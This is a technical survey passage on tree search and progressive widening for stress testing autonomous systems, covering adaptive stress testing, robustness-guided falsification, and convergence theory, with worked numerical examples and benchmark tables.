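Suppose a failure earns 1 and every other run earns 0, ignoring the likelihood of the disturbances for now. In the toy encounter between two aircraft, the search first tries an upward gust, a downward gust and calm air once each. All three average rewards are 0, so the search chooses by the bonus alone, which depends only on how often it has taken a branch. If the fourth run takes "up", that branch's bonus falls below the other two, and the next two runs take "down" and "calm". After 300 runs without a failure, each branch has had 100. The same happens at the nodes below, so each pair of gusts gets about 33 runs. The value of c makes no difference because it multiplies every bonus equally.

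If the branches are random seeds, the search allocates its runs without regard to the disturbances those seeds produce, so it amounts to random sampling with extra bookkeeping. Each run is as likely to fail as a direct Monte Carlo run, but many runs share their opening disturbances, so fewer distinct ones are tested. Suppose a failure requires a first gust that occurs once in a thousand draws. Two thousand independent runs have an 86 per cent chance of including such a gust. If the tree instead uses 200 first gusts ten times each, the chance is 18 per cent. The average number of runs with the right gust is two in both cases, but in the tree they come in batches of ten.

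Kozak and Hottovy (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for a single target search game*, proved that when a hidden target is equally likely to be anywhere on a square grid, UCT comes to behave, on large grids, like a random walk that avoids squares it has already visited. This is better than an ordinary random walk, which wastes steps revisiting squares. A stress test gains little from avoiding repeats, because random draws of continuous disturbances almost never repeat.

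Go programs avoid this problem, although they also get a reward only at the end of a game. *LightZero* (2023) points out that every board game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so even poor play produces useful information. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles, only the goal earns a reward. MuZero, a game-playing program that uses tree search, made little progress on some of these puzzles in a million steps. *LightZero* hypothesizes that running more simulations would not help much.

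In AST, safe runs do not all score the same, because each step also earns the log-likelihood of its disturbance. A normally distributed gust two standard deviations from its mean earns 2 points less than a gust at the mean, so ten such gusts lower the total by 20. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances. A search that has not yet found a failure may therefore learn to prefer ordinary, safe runs over the unlikely ones that could lead to failure.

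### A needle in a haystack

A cleverer rule for choosing branches would not solve this. Suppose there are M possible sequences of disturbances, exactly one ends in failure, and each is equally likely to be the one. A method that never repeats a sequence finds the failure on any given try with probability 1/M. The average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + M) / M = (M + 1) / 2

No method can do better, because every try before the one that finds the failure gives the same result. Even a method that adapts to its results is therefore working through a list fixed in advance, and the failing sequence is equally likely to be anywhere on that list. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives this as a theorem of Droste, Jansen and Wegener.

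With three kinds of gust and ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and finding the only one that fails takes 29,525 runs on average. With 50 steps, a computer doing a billion runs a second would need about 11 million years on average. If F of the M sequences fail, scattered without any pattern, the average falls to (M + 1)/(F + 1) runs. When there are many failing sequences but they make up only one in a million of the total, the average is about a million runs, the same as for direct Monte Carlo.

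A little more information can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a run consists of 50 gusts, each up or down, and the simulator reports after every run how many gusts match the failing sequence. A tester can then find the failure within 51 runs by reversing one gust at a time and keeping each change that raises the count. Without the count, the search would take about 560 trillion runs on average. According to Doerr, the best methods need even fewer runs, on the order of n/log n for n gusts.

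### Miss distance and robustness

No real simulator outputs the number of correct disturbances, but miss distance can provide some of the same guidance. It lets the search rank two runs that both ended safely, which Lee and colleagues say can greatly speed up the search. In the toy encounter, the "up" branch averages −7 and the "down" branch −12, so the search can favor "up" long before it has found a near mid-air collision.

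Falsification tools usually derive their score from the safety requirement. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, and the tool computes a robustness value for each run. If a car's speed must always stay below 120, the robustness is 120 minus the car's top speed during the run. A run that peaks at 80 scores 40, and one that peaks at 110 scores 10. Both satisfy the requirement, but the faster run is closer to breaking it. A run that peaks at 125 scores −5, and any negative score means the run violated the requirement.

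When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two margins. When it joins them with "or", its robustness is the larger. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes robustness as the amount by which the system's output could change before it broke the requirement.

Neither score is certain to help, because each works only if a failure is easier to reach from states with better scores. Kozak and Hottovy needed a similar condition to prove that tree search moves towards a target whose position is known. They assumed that a random search takes less time on average when it starts closer to the target.

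Tree search also depends on early disturbances having a visible effect on the averages. Suppose the miss distance depends equally on 50 random gusts. A first gust that is one standard deviation more dangerous than average shifts the miss distance by one unit, while the combined effect of the other 49 has a standard deviation of about seven units. The search would need about 400 runs on each of two branches to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. In Lee and colleagues' two-aircraft tests, each seed at the root got only about six visits. The real problem may be milder, since early disturbances often matter more than late ones because a small change of course has longer to take effect.

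### A crosswalk without a distance score

Koren and Kochenderfer tested AST without a distance score in two of three versions of a simulated crosswalk. A car approaches at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. At each step, the search chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Each has two components, so the search sets six numbers per step. A run without a collision receives a penalty of about 100,000 points, and each step adds a larger penalty the further its disturbance is from the expected one.

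The study compared three search methods. The tree search used c = 100. Deep reinforcement learning trained a neural network to choose the disturbances. The third, Go-Explore, came from work on video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete several tasks before earning any reward.

Go-Explore keeps a pool of situations it has reached, called cells. In this study, a cell is a time step combined with a rounded version of the disturbance at that step. Each run starts from a randomly chosen cell, favoring cells that have a high estimated value or that the search has rarely chosen or reached. The algorithm replays the disturbances that led to the cell, then continues with random ones and adds any new cells to the pool. Each method ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

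| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's starting distance from the middle of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Tree search | found failures | found failures | none |
| Deep reinforcement learning | found failures | none | none |
| Go-Explore | found failures | found failures | found failures |

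The methods that were good at finding failures were not always good at finding likely ones. Deep reinforcement learning found the most likely failure in the easy scenario, and in the medium one tree search found failures that were more likely than Go-Explore's. Koren and Kochenderfer then refined each failure by training a neural network on it, starting from the last steps of the failing run and working backwards, and this improved the result in every case.

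Koren and Kochenderfer attribute the collapse of deep reinforcement learning to the lack of a distance score. That is plausible, but they never ran the same scenario both with and without the score. The pedestrian also starts two metres further away in the medium scenario, and the easy scenario is set up so that the average disturbance already causes a collision.

The rollouts may explain much of the tree search's success in the medium scenario. They drew disturbances uniformly from the whole permitted range, so extreme disturbances were much more common than in nature. Random seeds, as in Lee and colleagues' version, produce disturbances in their natural proportions, so they would probably have taken longer to cause a crash.

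The hard scenario covers the same five seconds as the medium one, with twice as many disturbances. This makes the tree deeper and may also make the failure rarer. If each random push on the pedestrian has the same spread as before but lasts half as long, more of the pushes cancel out, and the spread of the pedestrian's final speed shrinks by a factor of √2. Under a normal distribution, a change of speed that was four standard deviations from the mean, with a probability of about 1 in 32,000, would now be 5.7 standard deviations away, with a probability of about 1 in 130 million. Go-Explore's results were still similar to those in the medium scenario after adjusting for the number of steps.

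### When the score points the wrong way

A poor score can be worse for the search than no score. Suppose a car must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment the robustness is the larger of two margins: 4,000 minus the engine speed, and the car's speed minus 20. At 2,500 revolutions per minute and a speed of 30, the margins are 1,500 and 10, so the robustness is 1,500. Slowing the car to 25 doesn't change the robustness, even though a failure requires a speed of 20 or less.

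Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, dealt with this by treating the two conditions as the arms of a bandit. A rule such as UCB1 chooses a condition, and a local search then tries to lower only that condition's robustness. The arm's reward is the improvement relative to earlier robustness values, so the units cancel out. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results.

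*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of trouble that units don't cause. A car must either keep its speed below 100 for the first 29 seconds or keep it above 65 during the last second, so it can break the requirement only by going fast and then braking. The robustness is the larger of the two margins.

Among runs at a steady speed, the lowest robustness is 17.5, at a speed of 82.5. The car must first exceed that speed to break the requirement. At a steady 110, the early margin is −10 but the late margin is 45, so the robustness rises to 45 and the run looks safer. If the car reaches 110 and then brakes to 60, the robustness drops to −5. A search that changes only the early part of the run will therefore return to lower speeds, unless the run also happens to end with hard braking.

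### Tree search above, local search below

Zhang and colleagues divided the search between two layers to avoid such traps. They split each run into a few time segments, usually five, and held the inputs constant within each. For the car, the tree divides the throttle range into three parts and the brake range into five, which gives 15 regions for each segment. A branch fixes the region for one segment but leaves the exact values open.

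A local optimiser fills in those values. Each time the tree adds a node, the optimiser spends 5 to 15 seconds searching for the inputs with the lowest robustness within the chosen regions, with later segments left free. The lowest value it finds replaces the result of a random rollout. A node takes the lowest value among its children instead of their average, so one continuation with low robustness is enough to make an early choice look promising. After 20 to 40 nodes, the optimiser spends up to 300 more seconds on the best sequence of regions. The full tree for the car would have 813,616 nodes.

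The benchmarks were a car with an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller and a floating robot. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random inputs and with Breach, a falsification tool that uses local search alone. They tried three local optimisers and ran every combination ten times. The table pools the three optimisers, so each figure comes from 30 trials, except those for random inputs.

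| Requirement to break | Random inputs | Local search alone | Tree and local search | With progressive widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed is at least 20 in third gear | 100% | 53% | 97% | 97% |
| Speed does not stay between 53 and 57 | 10% | 43% | 93% | 87% |
| No high speed followed by braking | 0% | 13% | 73% | 73% |
| No sudden drop in engine speed | 0% | 20% | 77% | 100% |
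| Fuel mixture stays within 5% of target | 60% | 67% | 83% | 93% |
| No lasting fuel deviation above 1% | 100% | 30% | 57% | 67% |
| Robot does not reach its goal | 40% | 43% | 100% | 87% |

The tree helped most where local search alone usually failed, but it could be slow. On the braking requirement, with the optimiser that performed best in local search alone, successful runs took an average of 787 seconds with the tree and 209 without it. Zhang and colleagues chose each optimiser's settings because they worked well across these same benchmarks, which probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

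On two requirements, random inputs succeeded every time but guided search did not. The third-gear requirement gives no guidance until the car reaches third gear, because its robustness records the gear only as right or wrong. With one optimiser, local search alone failed in all ten trials. For the lasting fuel deviation, guidance seems to have made the search worse, since the tree only partly made up for the weakness of the local search. A tester would do well to try some random runs first.

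The exploration constant c mattered a good deal on the braking requirement. The method rescales robustness so that each branch's value lies between 0 and 1, and c = 1 then gives the same bonus as UCB1. With c = 0.02, which makes the search nearly greedy, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, compared with 19 at c = 0.2 and 20 at both c = 0.5 and c = 1. The nearly greedy search's lower success rate fits the problem, because the early signs are misleading here.

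*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), written by four of the paper's five authors, called putting robustness into the UCT formula "plausible, but nevertheless questionable". A game program reaches winning positions many times and can count them, whereas a falsifier stops at its first success and has only a heuristic score until then. The 2018 paper's tree search picks at random among four ways of choosing the next input, two of which ignore robustness. It also tries simple, extreme inputs before finer ones. It found violations faster and more reliably than random sampling and Breach on standard benchmarks, although its preference for simple inputs may have contributed as much as its more cautious use of robustness.

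### Guidance from learned models

More recent work tries to learn more from each safe run. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) trains a neural network or a decision tree to imitate the system under test. A decision tree splits its inputs by simple thresholds, so engineers can see which combinations it predicts will break the requirement, and the search then concentrates on those. With decision trees, the method efficiently found several different failures on benchmarks from a 2024 falsification competition. An imitation trained only on safe runs still has to extrapolate to unsafe ones, so it needs outputs that change as a failure approaches.

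Coverage, a measure of how much of a system's behavior the tests have exercised, offers some guidance when robustness does not. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool for systems with neural network controllers. Its inner loop lowers robustness by local search, while its outer loop keeps inputs that increase coverage, even if they have not produced a failure.

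In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a language model proposes the inputs. After each run, the prompt is updated with the input, its robustness, the values of the output signals and the moment that determined the robustness. The prompt also names the signals in ordinary language, and the paper reports that such information makes the search substantially more effective.

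The names matter because the needle-in-a-haystack bound assumes that all sequences are equally plausible at the start. A model that has learned what a throttle and a brake do can propose speeding up and then braking hard as a promising sequence, even if the robustness value rises at first.

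## How does progressive widening ration new disturbances, and what does that cost?

Even a well-guided search has to divide its runs between new disturbances and ones it has already tried. UCB1 can't do this when disturbances are continuous, because every untried branch has an infinite bonus and a node never runs out of untried branches. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that UCT then never tries the same action twice, so the tree stays one layer deep.

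Progressive widening overrides the infinite bonus. A node that the search has visited N times gets a new branch only if it has fewer than k·N^α branches, where α is between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85 in all their aircraft experiments. With those values, a node gets its first four seeds on visits 1, 3, 6 and 9. By the time the root has its 320 seeds, only about one visit in seven adds a new one.

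### A rule borrowed from Go

A Go board has 361 points, so a program often has hundreds of legal moves, most of them bad. Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, used records of past games to rate the features of a move, such as the pattern of stones around it. The ratings give every legal move a probability, even in new positions. Coulom's program searched only the top-rated moves at first and added others as it visited the position more often. Guillaume Chaslot and colleagues published a similar method, progressive unpruning, in the same year.

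In Go, the program loses little by ignoring lower-ranked moves for a while, because a good move is usually near the top of the ranking. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also say that widening was especially effective when the search tried a set of preferred actions first.

AST adopted the limit but not the ranking. Every new seed is a uniform random draw, so the three-hundredth is as likely to be useful as the first. If the disturbance that matters is rare, the search won't find it until the rule has admitted enough seeds for one of them to produce it.

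### How many arms are enough?

The limit is a power of the number of visits, a form that also appears in the theory of bandits with more arms than anyone could try. In *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008) divide exploration into discovery (pulling a new arm) and sampling (pulling a known arm again to learn its value more precisely).

No strategy can do well without some assumption about how common good arms are. Wang and colleagues assume that the probability that a new arm's mean is within ε of the best possible mean is proportional to ε^β. Halving ε then halves the share of arms within that distance if β is 1, and divides it by 32 if β is 5.

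Suppose the gambler tries K arms in n pulls. The best of them will fall short of the ideal by about K^(−1/β), which costs n·K^(−1/β) over all the pulls. Working out which arm is best costs an amount roughly proportional to K. The total is lowest when the two costs are about equal:

n·K^(−1/β) = K, so K = n^(β/(1+β))

For β of 1 or more, Wang and colleagues proved that regret grows at this same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no strategy can improve on it. One of their algorithms adds a new arm whenever the number tried so far is below n^(β/(1+β)), which is progressive widening with k = 1 and α = β/(1+β).

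Under this formula, an α of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The α of 0.85 used in the aircraft experiments corresponds to a β of about 5.7, at which halving ε makes good disturbances about 50 times rarer. A high α is therefore a reasonable choice when good disturbances are scarce.

However, the theory fits some failures poorly, because it describes arms that become gradually scarcer as the standard rises. There is no such gradual change if one disturbance in a thousand causes a failure and the other 999 do nothing. About 3,000 draws would then give a 95 per cent chance of finding one that causes a failure, whether the budget is ten thousand runs or ten million. A rule based only on the number of visits can't take this into account.

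Wang and colleagues also found that their gambler could use a much smaller exploration bonus than usual, based on ln ln t instead of ln t, because missing a good arm through bad luck does little harm when there are many others to discover. But a tester whose only dangerous seed looks harmless at first may wait a long time to find another.

Regret counts every pull, so it doesn't quite fit the tester's problem either. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko) studies the case where only the final choice counts. The gambler must try enough arms to have a good chance of including a good one, but few enough to judge each accurately. AST avoids part of this dilemma because a recorded failure replays exactly from its seeds and needs no further runs to confirm it. Repeat visits are worthwhile only if they lead the search to a failure it would otherwise have missed,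 or to a more likely one.

### The price of a rare disturbance

Suppose a fraction q of the disturbances at a node lead to failure. The search can expect one among the node's branches after about 1/q draws. Direct Monte Carlo makes a new draw on every run, so it needs about 1/q runs. With progressive widening, a node has only k·N^α branches after N visits. Setting this equal to 1/q gives

N = (1/(qk))^(1/α)

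For q = 0.001 and the aircraft settings, 1/(qk) is 2,000, and 2,000^(1/0.85) is about 7,600 visits. The table compares three pairs of settings.

| Disturbances that lead to failure | Direct Monte Carlo | k = 0.5, α = 0.85 | k = 3, α = 0.5 | k = 0.5, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 510 | 1,100 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,600 | 111,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 | 11 million | 400 million |

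The exponent α matters most. A disturbance that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many visits to appear when α = 0.5, but only about 15 times as many when α = 0.85.

Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations for each two-aircraft encounter, far fewer than 7,600. The 320 seeds at the root would include a one-in-a-thousand disturbance with a probability of only 27 per cent, against 86 per cent for direct Monte Carlo. The root is the best case because every run passes through it, while nodes further down get far fewer visits and so far fewer draws.

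The factor k matters most at nodes with few visits. With k = 3 and α = 0.5, roughly the first ten visits to a node all add new branches, whereas the aircraft settings force a repeat on the second visit. The k = 3 settings allow more branches than the aircraft settings up to about 170 visits and fewer after that. In a tree of 2,000 runs with fairly even visits, only the root is visited more often than that, so the k = 3 settings would make this tree narrower at the root, where rare first disturbances have to appear, and wider everywhere else.

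### The limit applies only near the root

Widening doesn't apply to rollouts, which draw a new seed at every step, and with the aircraft settings most runs leave the tree very early.

If the search spreads its 2,000 runs evenly, each of the 320 root seeds gets about six visits. The first visit creates the seed's node and goes straight into a rollout. The next five add two children to the node, and a seventh would add a third. Each child gets only two or three visits, so the tree hardly branches below it. Under the widening rule, none of the six visits gets more than four steps into the encounter before the rollout begins.

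| Step of the encounter | Runs with a fresh disturbance at that step, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 320 |
| 2 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 1,700 |
| 4 to 50 | 2,000 |

On average, a run repeats only one or two of its 50 disturbances. If a failure needs a rare disturbance at step 30, the tree search is as likely to draw it as direct Monte Carlo is. The disadvantage shown in the previous table applies to the first few steps, which are often the ones that matter most.

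### What repeat visits buy

Returning to a seed gives a better estimate of its average, since one rollout is weak evidence about the step that came before it. It also lets the search look for a second bad disturbance after a first, whereas direct Monte Carlo has to draw both by chance in the same run.

Suppose a failure requires a bad first gust, which has a probability of 1 in 20, and then a combination of later gusts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Direct Monte Carlo would find an average of 0.1 failures in 2,000 runs. About 16 of the 320 seeds at the root of the search tree produce bad gusts. If the search visits all seeds evenly, 100 runs start with a bad gust and the expected number of failures is still 0.1. But if the search can identify the bad gusts from the miss distance and spends half its runs on them, the expected number rises to 1.

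Progressive widening therefore helps when a fairly common early disturbance raises the risk of failure and the averages reflect that increase, but it hurts the search when failure depends entirely on one rare early disturbance. If the search visits seeds evenly, widening has almost no benefit, because repeat visits are no more likely to go to dangerous seeds than to harmless ones.

Uneven visiting also makes the tree deeper. In the extreme case, every repeat visit at every node goes to the same branch. The root still gets its 320 seeds, but one of them receives nearly 1,700 runs, enough for about 275 children. One of those children receives about 1,400 runs, and the pattern continues at each level below. The tree would reach about 25 steps, or half the encounter, but every repeat run from the root would start with the same seed.

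Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026), in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, report a search that came close to this extreme. They used the seed-based tree search to plan laboratory tests of computer chips. Each step of the plan sets a voltage, current, temperature and duration, with the aim of wearing the chip enough to measure one kind of ageing without destroying it by another. They set k to 3 and α to 0.5, and ran 5,000 iterations on a simulated chip.

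The share of runs that succeeded rose from 20 per cent in the first 500 to 54 per cent in the last 500. By the end, a single seed at the root had taken 97 per cent of all visits. It had led since about the 150th run, when the rule allowed at most 37 seeds, so the search settled on its first step after trying few alternatives.

Each step had 288 possible settings. The root had 70 seeds at the end, well below the 212 the rule allows. Seventy random seeds would cover about 62 different settings. That coverage is enough for a planner, who needs one good plan, but a tester with the same tree would have tried just over a fifth of the possible first steps, most of them only briefly.

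Another experiment by Elhagrasy and colleagues shows why people accept these drawbacks. They repeated the search with 24, 288 and 875 possible settings, using 500 runs for each. The root had 30 seeds each time, because the limit depends on the number of visits, not the number of available actions. The success rate rose from 0 to 15 to 29 per cent as the grid became finer, and the tree didn't get any larger.

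On the coarsest grid, different seeds often produce the same setting. The grid has only 24 settings, and 30 seeds produce about 17 of them on average. The search treats seeds with the same setting as separate branches, so it splits the evidence about that setting between them. Continuous disturbances hardly ever repeat exactly, but near-duplicates split the evidence in the same wasteful way.

### When actions have random outcomes

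Limiting the number of actions isn't enough if the same action can lead to different states. Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees*, built a small example called the Trap problem to demonstrate this. A player starts at position 0 and takes two steps, each between 0 and 1 in length. Random noise adds up to 0.01 to every step. After each step the player receives a reward that depends on the position:

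- 70 points below position 1;
- nothing between 1 and 1.7, which is the trap;
- 100 points beyond 1.7.

The best plan is to take a first step between 0.7 and 1, which earns 70, and then jump over the trap for another 100, for a total of 170. A cautious player who stays below position 1 both times gets 140.

Because of the noise, the player never lands in exactly the same position twice. Even when the search repeats a first step, it reaches a new node with no record of earlier second steps. It has to choose the second step effectively at random, so it can never learn to jump.

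Ignoring the noise, a random second step from position 0.8 stays below the trap with probability 0.2, lands in it with probability 0.7 and clears it with probability 0.1. That step earns an average of 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 24 points, which brings the total to 94. From position 0, any second step stays below the trap, so the total is 140. The search therefore favors a tiny first step, even though moving to 0.8 and then choosing the best second step would score 170.

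Couëtoux and colleagues fixed this with double progressive widening, which limits the number of outcomes stored for each action as well as the number of actions. If the search has taken an action n times, it stores at most about k·n^α different next states. When it reaches the limit, it returns to a stored state instead of simulating a new outcome, choosing each state in proportion to how often it has come up. The stored states then get enough visits for the search to learn good second steps.

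In the experiments, double widening converged to 170 as computing time increased. Single widening got worse with more time and settled at 140. More runs made its averages more accurate, but they were averages over random second steps. When Couëtoux and colleagues tested a realistic problem, scheduling electricity production from reservoirs with random inflows, double widening had "disappointingly little effect". They did not prove that double widening converges, though Auger and colleagues later proved it for a modified version.

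AST doesn't need the second limit, because the seed fixes the noise. It also doesn't have to average over the noise, as a player of the Trap problem must, because it is searching for the noise itself.

This assumes, as Lee and colleagues state, that all the randomness in the simulator comes from the seeded generator. A simulator whose results depend on the timing of parallel processes, or on real hardware in the loop, may violate this assumption. Replaying a list of seeds would then lead to a slightly different state each time, as in the Trap problem. Double widening could help only if the tester could save a state and return to it, which a simulator that hides its state doesn't allow.

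### Proposing better disturbances

If the rule admits few new disturbances, it makes sense to choose them carefully. Ordinary widening draws each one without regard to the results so far. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2020), in *Voronoi Progressive Widening*, say this wastes computation on poor parts of the action space.

Their method keeps the limit on the number of actions but changes how it chooses new ones. With a fixed probability, the search draws the new action uniformly from the whole range. Otherwise it draws from the Voronoi cell of the best action so far, which contains every point closer to that action than to any other action tried. If a search has tried gusts of 2, 5 and 9 metres per second and 5 looks best, the cell runs from 3.5 to 7. Each new gust inside the cell makes it smaller, so the search gradually narrows toward the best strength.

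Lim and colleagues added the method to POMCPOW, a planner by Sunberg and Kochenderfer that works from noisy observations, and ran 1,000 simulations for each planner at each planning time. In one test, an agent chases a moving target around barriers. The new version did better at every planning time and reached an average reward of 25 in little more than a tenth of the time the original needed. In the other test, a simulated lunar landing, the new version did better with more than 0.1 seconds per decision. With less time, the two performed similarly, probably because the search rarely drew from the best cell.

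The method needs roughly accurate value estimates and a way to measure the distance between actions. Distance is usually easy to measure in a stress test, since a gust of 5 metres per second is closer to one of 6 than to one of 9. Good estimates are harder to get. If all runs without a failure score the same, there is no best cell to draw from.

Concentrating new draws on one cell also makes the search less likely to find unexpected failures elsewhere. Suppose half the new draws go to the best cell, and a dangerous region outside it takes up a thousandth of the range. With the aircraft settings, the search would need about 17,000 visits to expect one draw from that region, compared with 7,600 if all new draws came from the whole range.

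*Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs* (Lev-Yehudi, Novitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for improving actions that are already in the tree. The method estimates how an action's value would change if the action changed slightly, then moves the action in the direction that raises the value. For example, if a push slightly harder than 5 newtons looks better, the branch for 5 might become a branch for 5.2.

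The old results no longer quite apply after such a move, so the method keeps them but weights each one by the probability of its outcome under the new action divided by its probability under the old one. If a push changes from 5 to 5.2, an outcome that is twice as likely under the new push counts double. This lets the search adjust an action many times without restarting its statistics.

Lev-Yehudi and colleagues compared searches with and without this refinement in 20 tests, giving both sides the same number of simulations. The refinement gave significantly better results in ten, worse in three and no significant difference in seven. It helped most in two problems where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and made little difference in a lunar landing problem.

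The refined searches also took 10 to 35 times as long when the planner had access to the full state, and 2 to 20 times as long when it had only noisy observations. The slowdown matters less when each simulation is slow, provided the extra calculations don't need many more calls to the simulator.

Reweighting is a poor match for AST, even with a simulator that exposes everything. It relies on noise that the planner doesn't control, so pushes of 5 and 5.2 newtons can lead to the same state. In AST the search controls all the noise, so each disturbance leads to exactly one state. A slightly different disturbance normally leads to a different state, so the old results can't carry over. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues mention an earlier gradient method, VG-UCT, that has a convergence result for deterministic problems. It would suit a stress test better, but it still needs gradients, which a compiled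 program such as the ACAS X prototype doesn't provide.

Neither approach works with arbitrary seeds. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so sampling near the best seed does not help, and there is no gradient to follow.

Voronoi widening becomes possible once the simulator accepts the disturbances themselves, as in the gray-box mode of AdaStress. The simulator's state could still stay hidden, because the search can replay a list of disturbances just as it replays a list of seeds. For testers who can give the search this much access, Voronoi widening looks like the easier improvement to try first.

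## What has been proved about finding the best failure, and how fast?

A proof of convergence would show that the search finds the most likely failure if it runs for long enough, and a proof about speed would show how long that takes. Mathematicians have proved convergence for several versions of tree search, but not for the one that Lee and colleagues used, and the proved speeds are of little use for runs of 50 steps.

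Most of the theorems concern the average reward at the root of the tree. If that average approaches the best possible reward, nearly every run must be following a path close to the best one, so the search has found it. This is much more than testers need, since one good run is enough when AST records the best path it has seen.

### The gap in UCT's proof

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in 2006 with a proof that its estimates converge to the best achievable reward as the number of runs grows. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, argue that the proof is incomplete and cite Szepesvári on this point.

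The problem is that Kocsis and Szepesvári relied on a lemma that requires a form of independence, which the rewards inside a tree don't have. A slot machine's payouts are independent of each other, so the chance of a large error in their average shrinks exponentially as the gambler keeps pulling. Kocsis and Szepesvári needed regret at a node inside the tree to behave in a similar way. But in the toy encounter between two aircraft, the run that passed within 300 feet gives "up, calm" a good average, and this makes the search more likely to return there. The result of that one run therefore influences which rewards come next.

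The chance of a large error falls much faster if it shrinks exponentially than if it shrinks polynomially. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 after a certain number of runs, doubling the runs reduces it to about 1 in a million when it shrinks exponentially, but only to 1 in 4,000 when it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of runs. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed in 2009 that even in an ordinary bandit problem, the chance of unusually high regret under UCB shrinks only polynomially. Salomon and Audibert later proved that no rule can achieve exponential shrinkage in general unless it is given the total number of pulls in advance.

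UCT still converges. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, point out that a neglected branch's bonus keeps growing, so UCT visits every node of a finite tree infinitely often. Its regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs, but they also show that it can take an extraordinarily large number of runs to reach that stage.

### A larger bonus

Shah and colleagues repaired the proof by changing the algorithm. If a search has visited a node N times and taken one of its branches n times, their bonus for that branch is a constant times

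N^(1/4) / n^(1/2)

Shah and colleagues analysed a version of UCT that replaces the sqrt(ln N) in the bonus with N^(1/4). After a million visits, sqrt(ln N) is 3.7 and N^(1/4) is about 32, so the new rule explores neglected branches far more. The extra exploration makes up for the slower shrinkage of errors. Working upwards from the bottom of the tree, they proved that the error in the root's expected average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, apart from any error in the values the search uses at the leaves. They note that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, also used a polynomial bonus.

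The theorem requires deterministic transitions, which AST's seeds provide, and a finite number of actions. There are finitely many seeds, but the search in the theorem tries every action at a node before repeating any. With 32-bit seeds, it would need about 4.3 billion runs before it repeated a seed at the root.

The rate of 1/√N also hides a large constant. For a single node with K actions and rewards between −R and R, the main term of the bound is at least

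8R(K − 1) / (Δ²·√N)

where Δ is the gap between the best action and the second best. In the earlier example of two disturbances with failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, Δ is 0.0009. The bound on the error then falls below Δ itself only after about 10²⁰ runs. With billions of seeds, the best two will be almost tied, which makes Δ tiny and the bound enormous. Yet a tester would lose almost nothing by settling for the second-best seed.

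Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the result to actions with random outcomes whose probabilities stay fixed. They explain that a user who can estimate Δ can calculate suitable exploration constants, and then the number of runs needed for a given accuracy. A tester who has not yet seen a failure has little basis for estimating Δ.

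Convergence also holds for some planners that care about more than the average. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, proved it for a planner that minimises

(1/β) · ln(average of exp(β × cost))

A larger β gives more weight to the worst outcomes. It also weakens the guarantee, because the error bound contains the factor exp(2βR), where costs lie between −R and R.

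Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and a loss of R, and every other run has zero loss. The catastrophe noticeably affects the planner's objective only once exp(βR) reaches about 1/p. At that point the factor is about 1/p², or about a trillion for a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

### Infinitely many disturbances

*Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, 2013) proves convergence for nodes with infinitely many actions. The search uses double progressive widening and, like AST, only needs a way to draw actions at random. Rewards arrive at the end of each run and lie between 0 and 1.

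The theorem assumes that good actions are not too rare. For any margin Δ > 0, a randomly drawn action at any node must come within Δ of the best possible value with probability at least min(1, θ·Δ^p), where the constants θ and p are the same throughout the tree. Wang and colleagues made a similar assumption about bandits with infinitely many arms.

The theorem also prescribes the settings of the search. Let D be the number of steps in a run and d the number already taken. A node visited N times has N^α actions, rounded down, and an action tried n times gets a bonus of sqrt(N^e / n), where

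α = 1 / (10(D − d) − 3)

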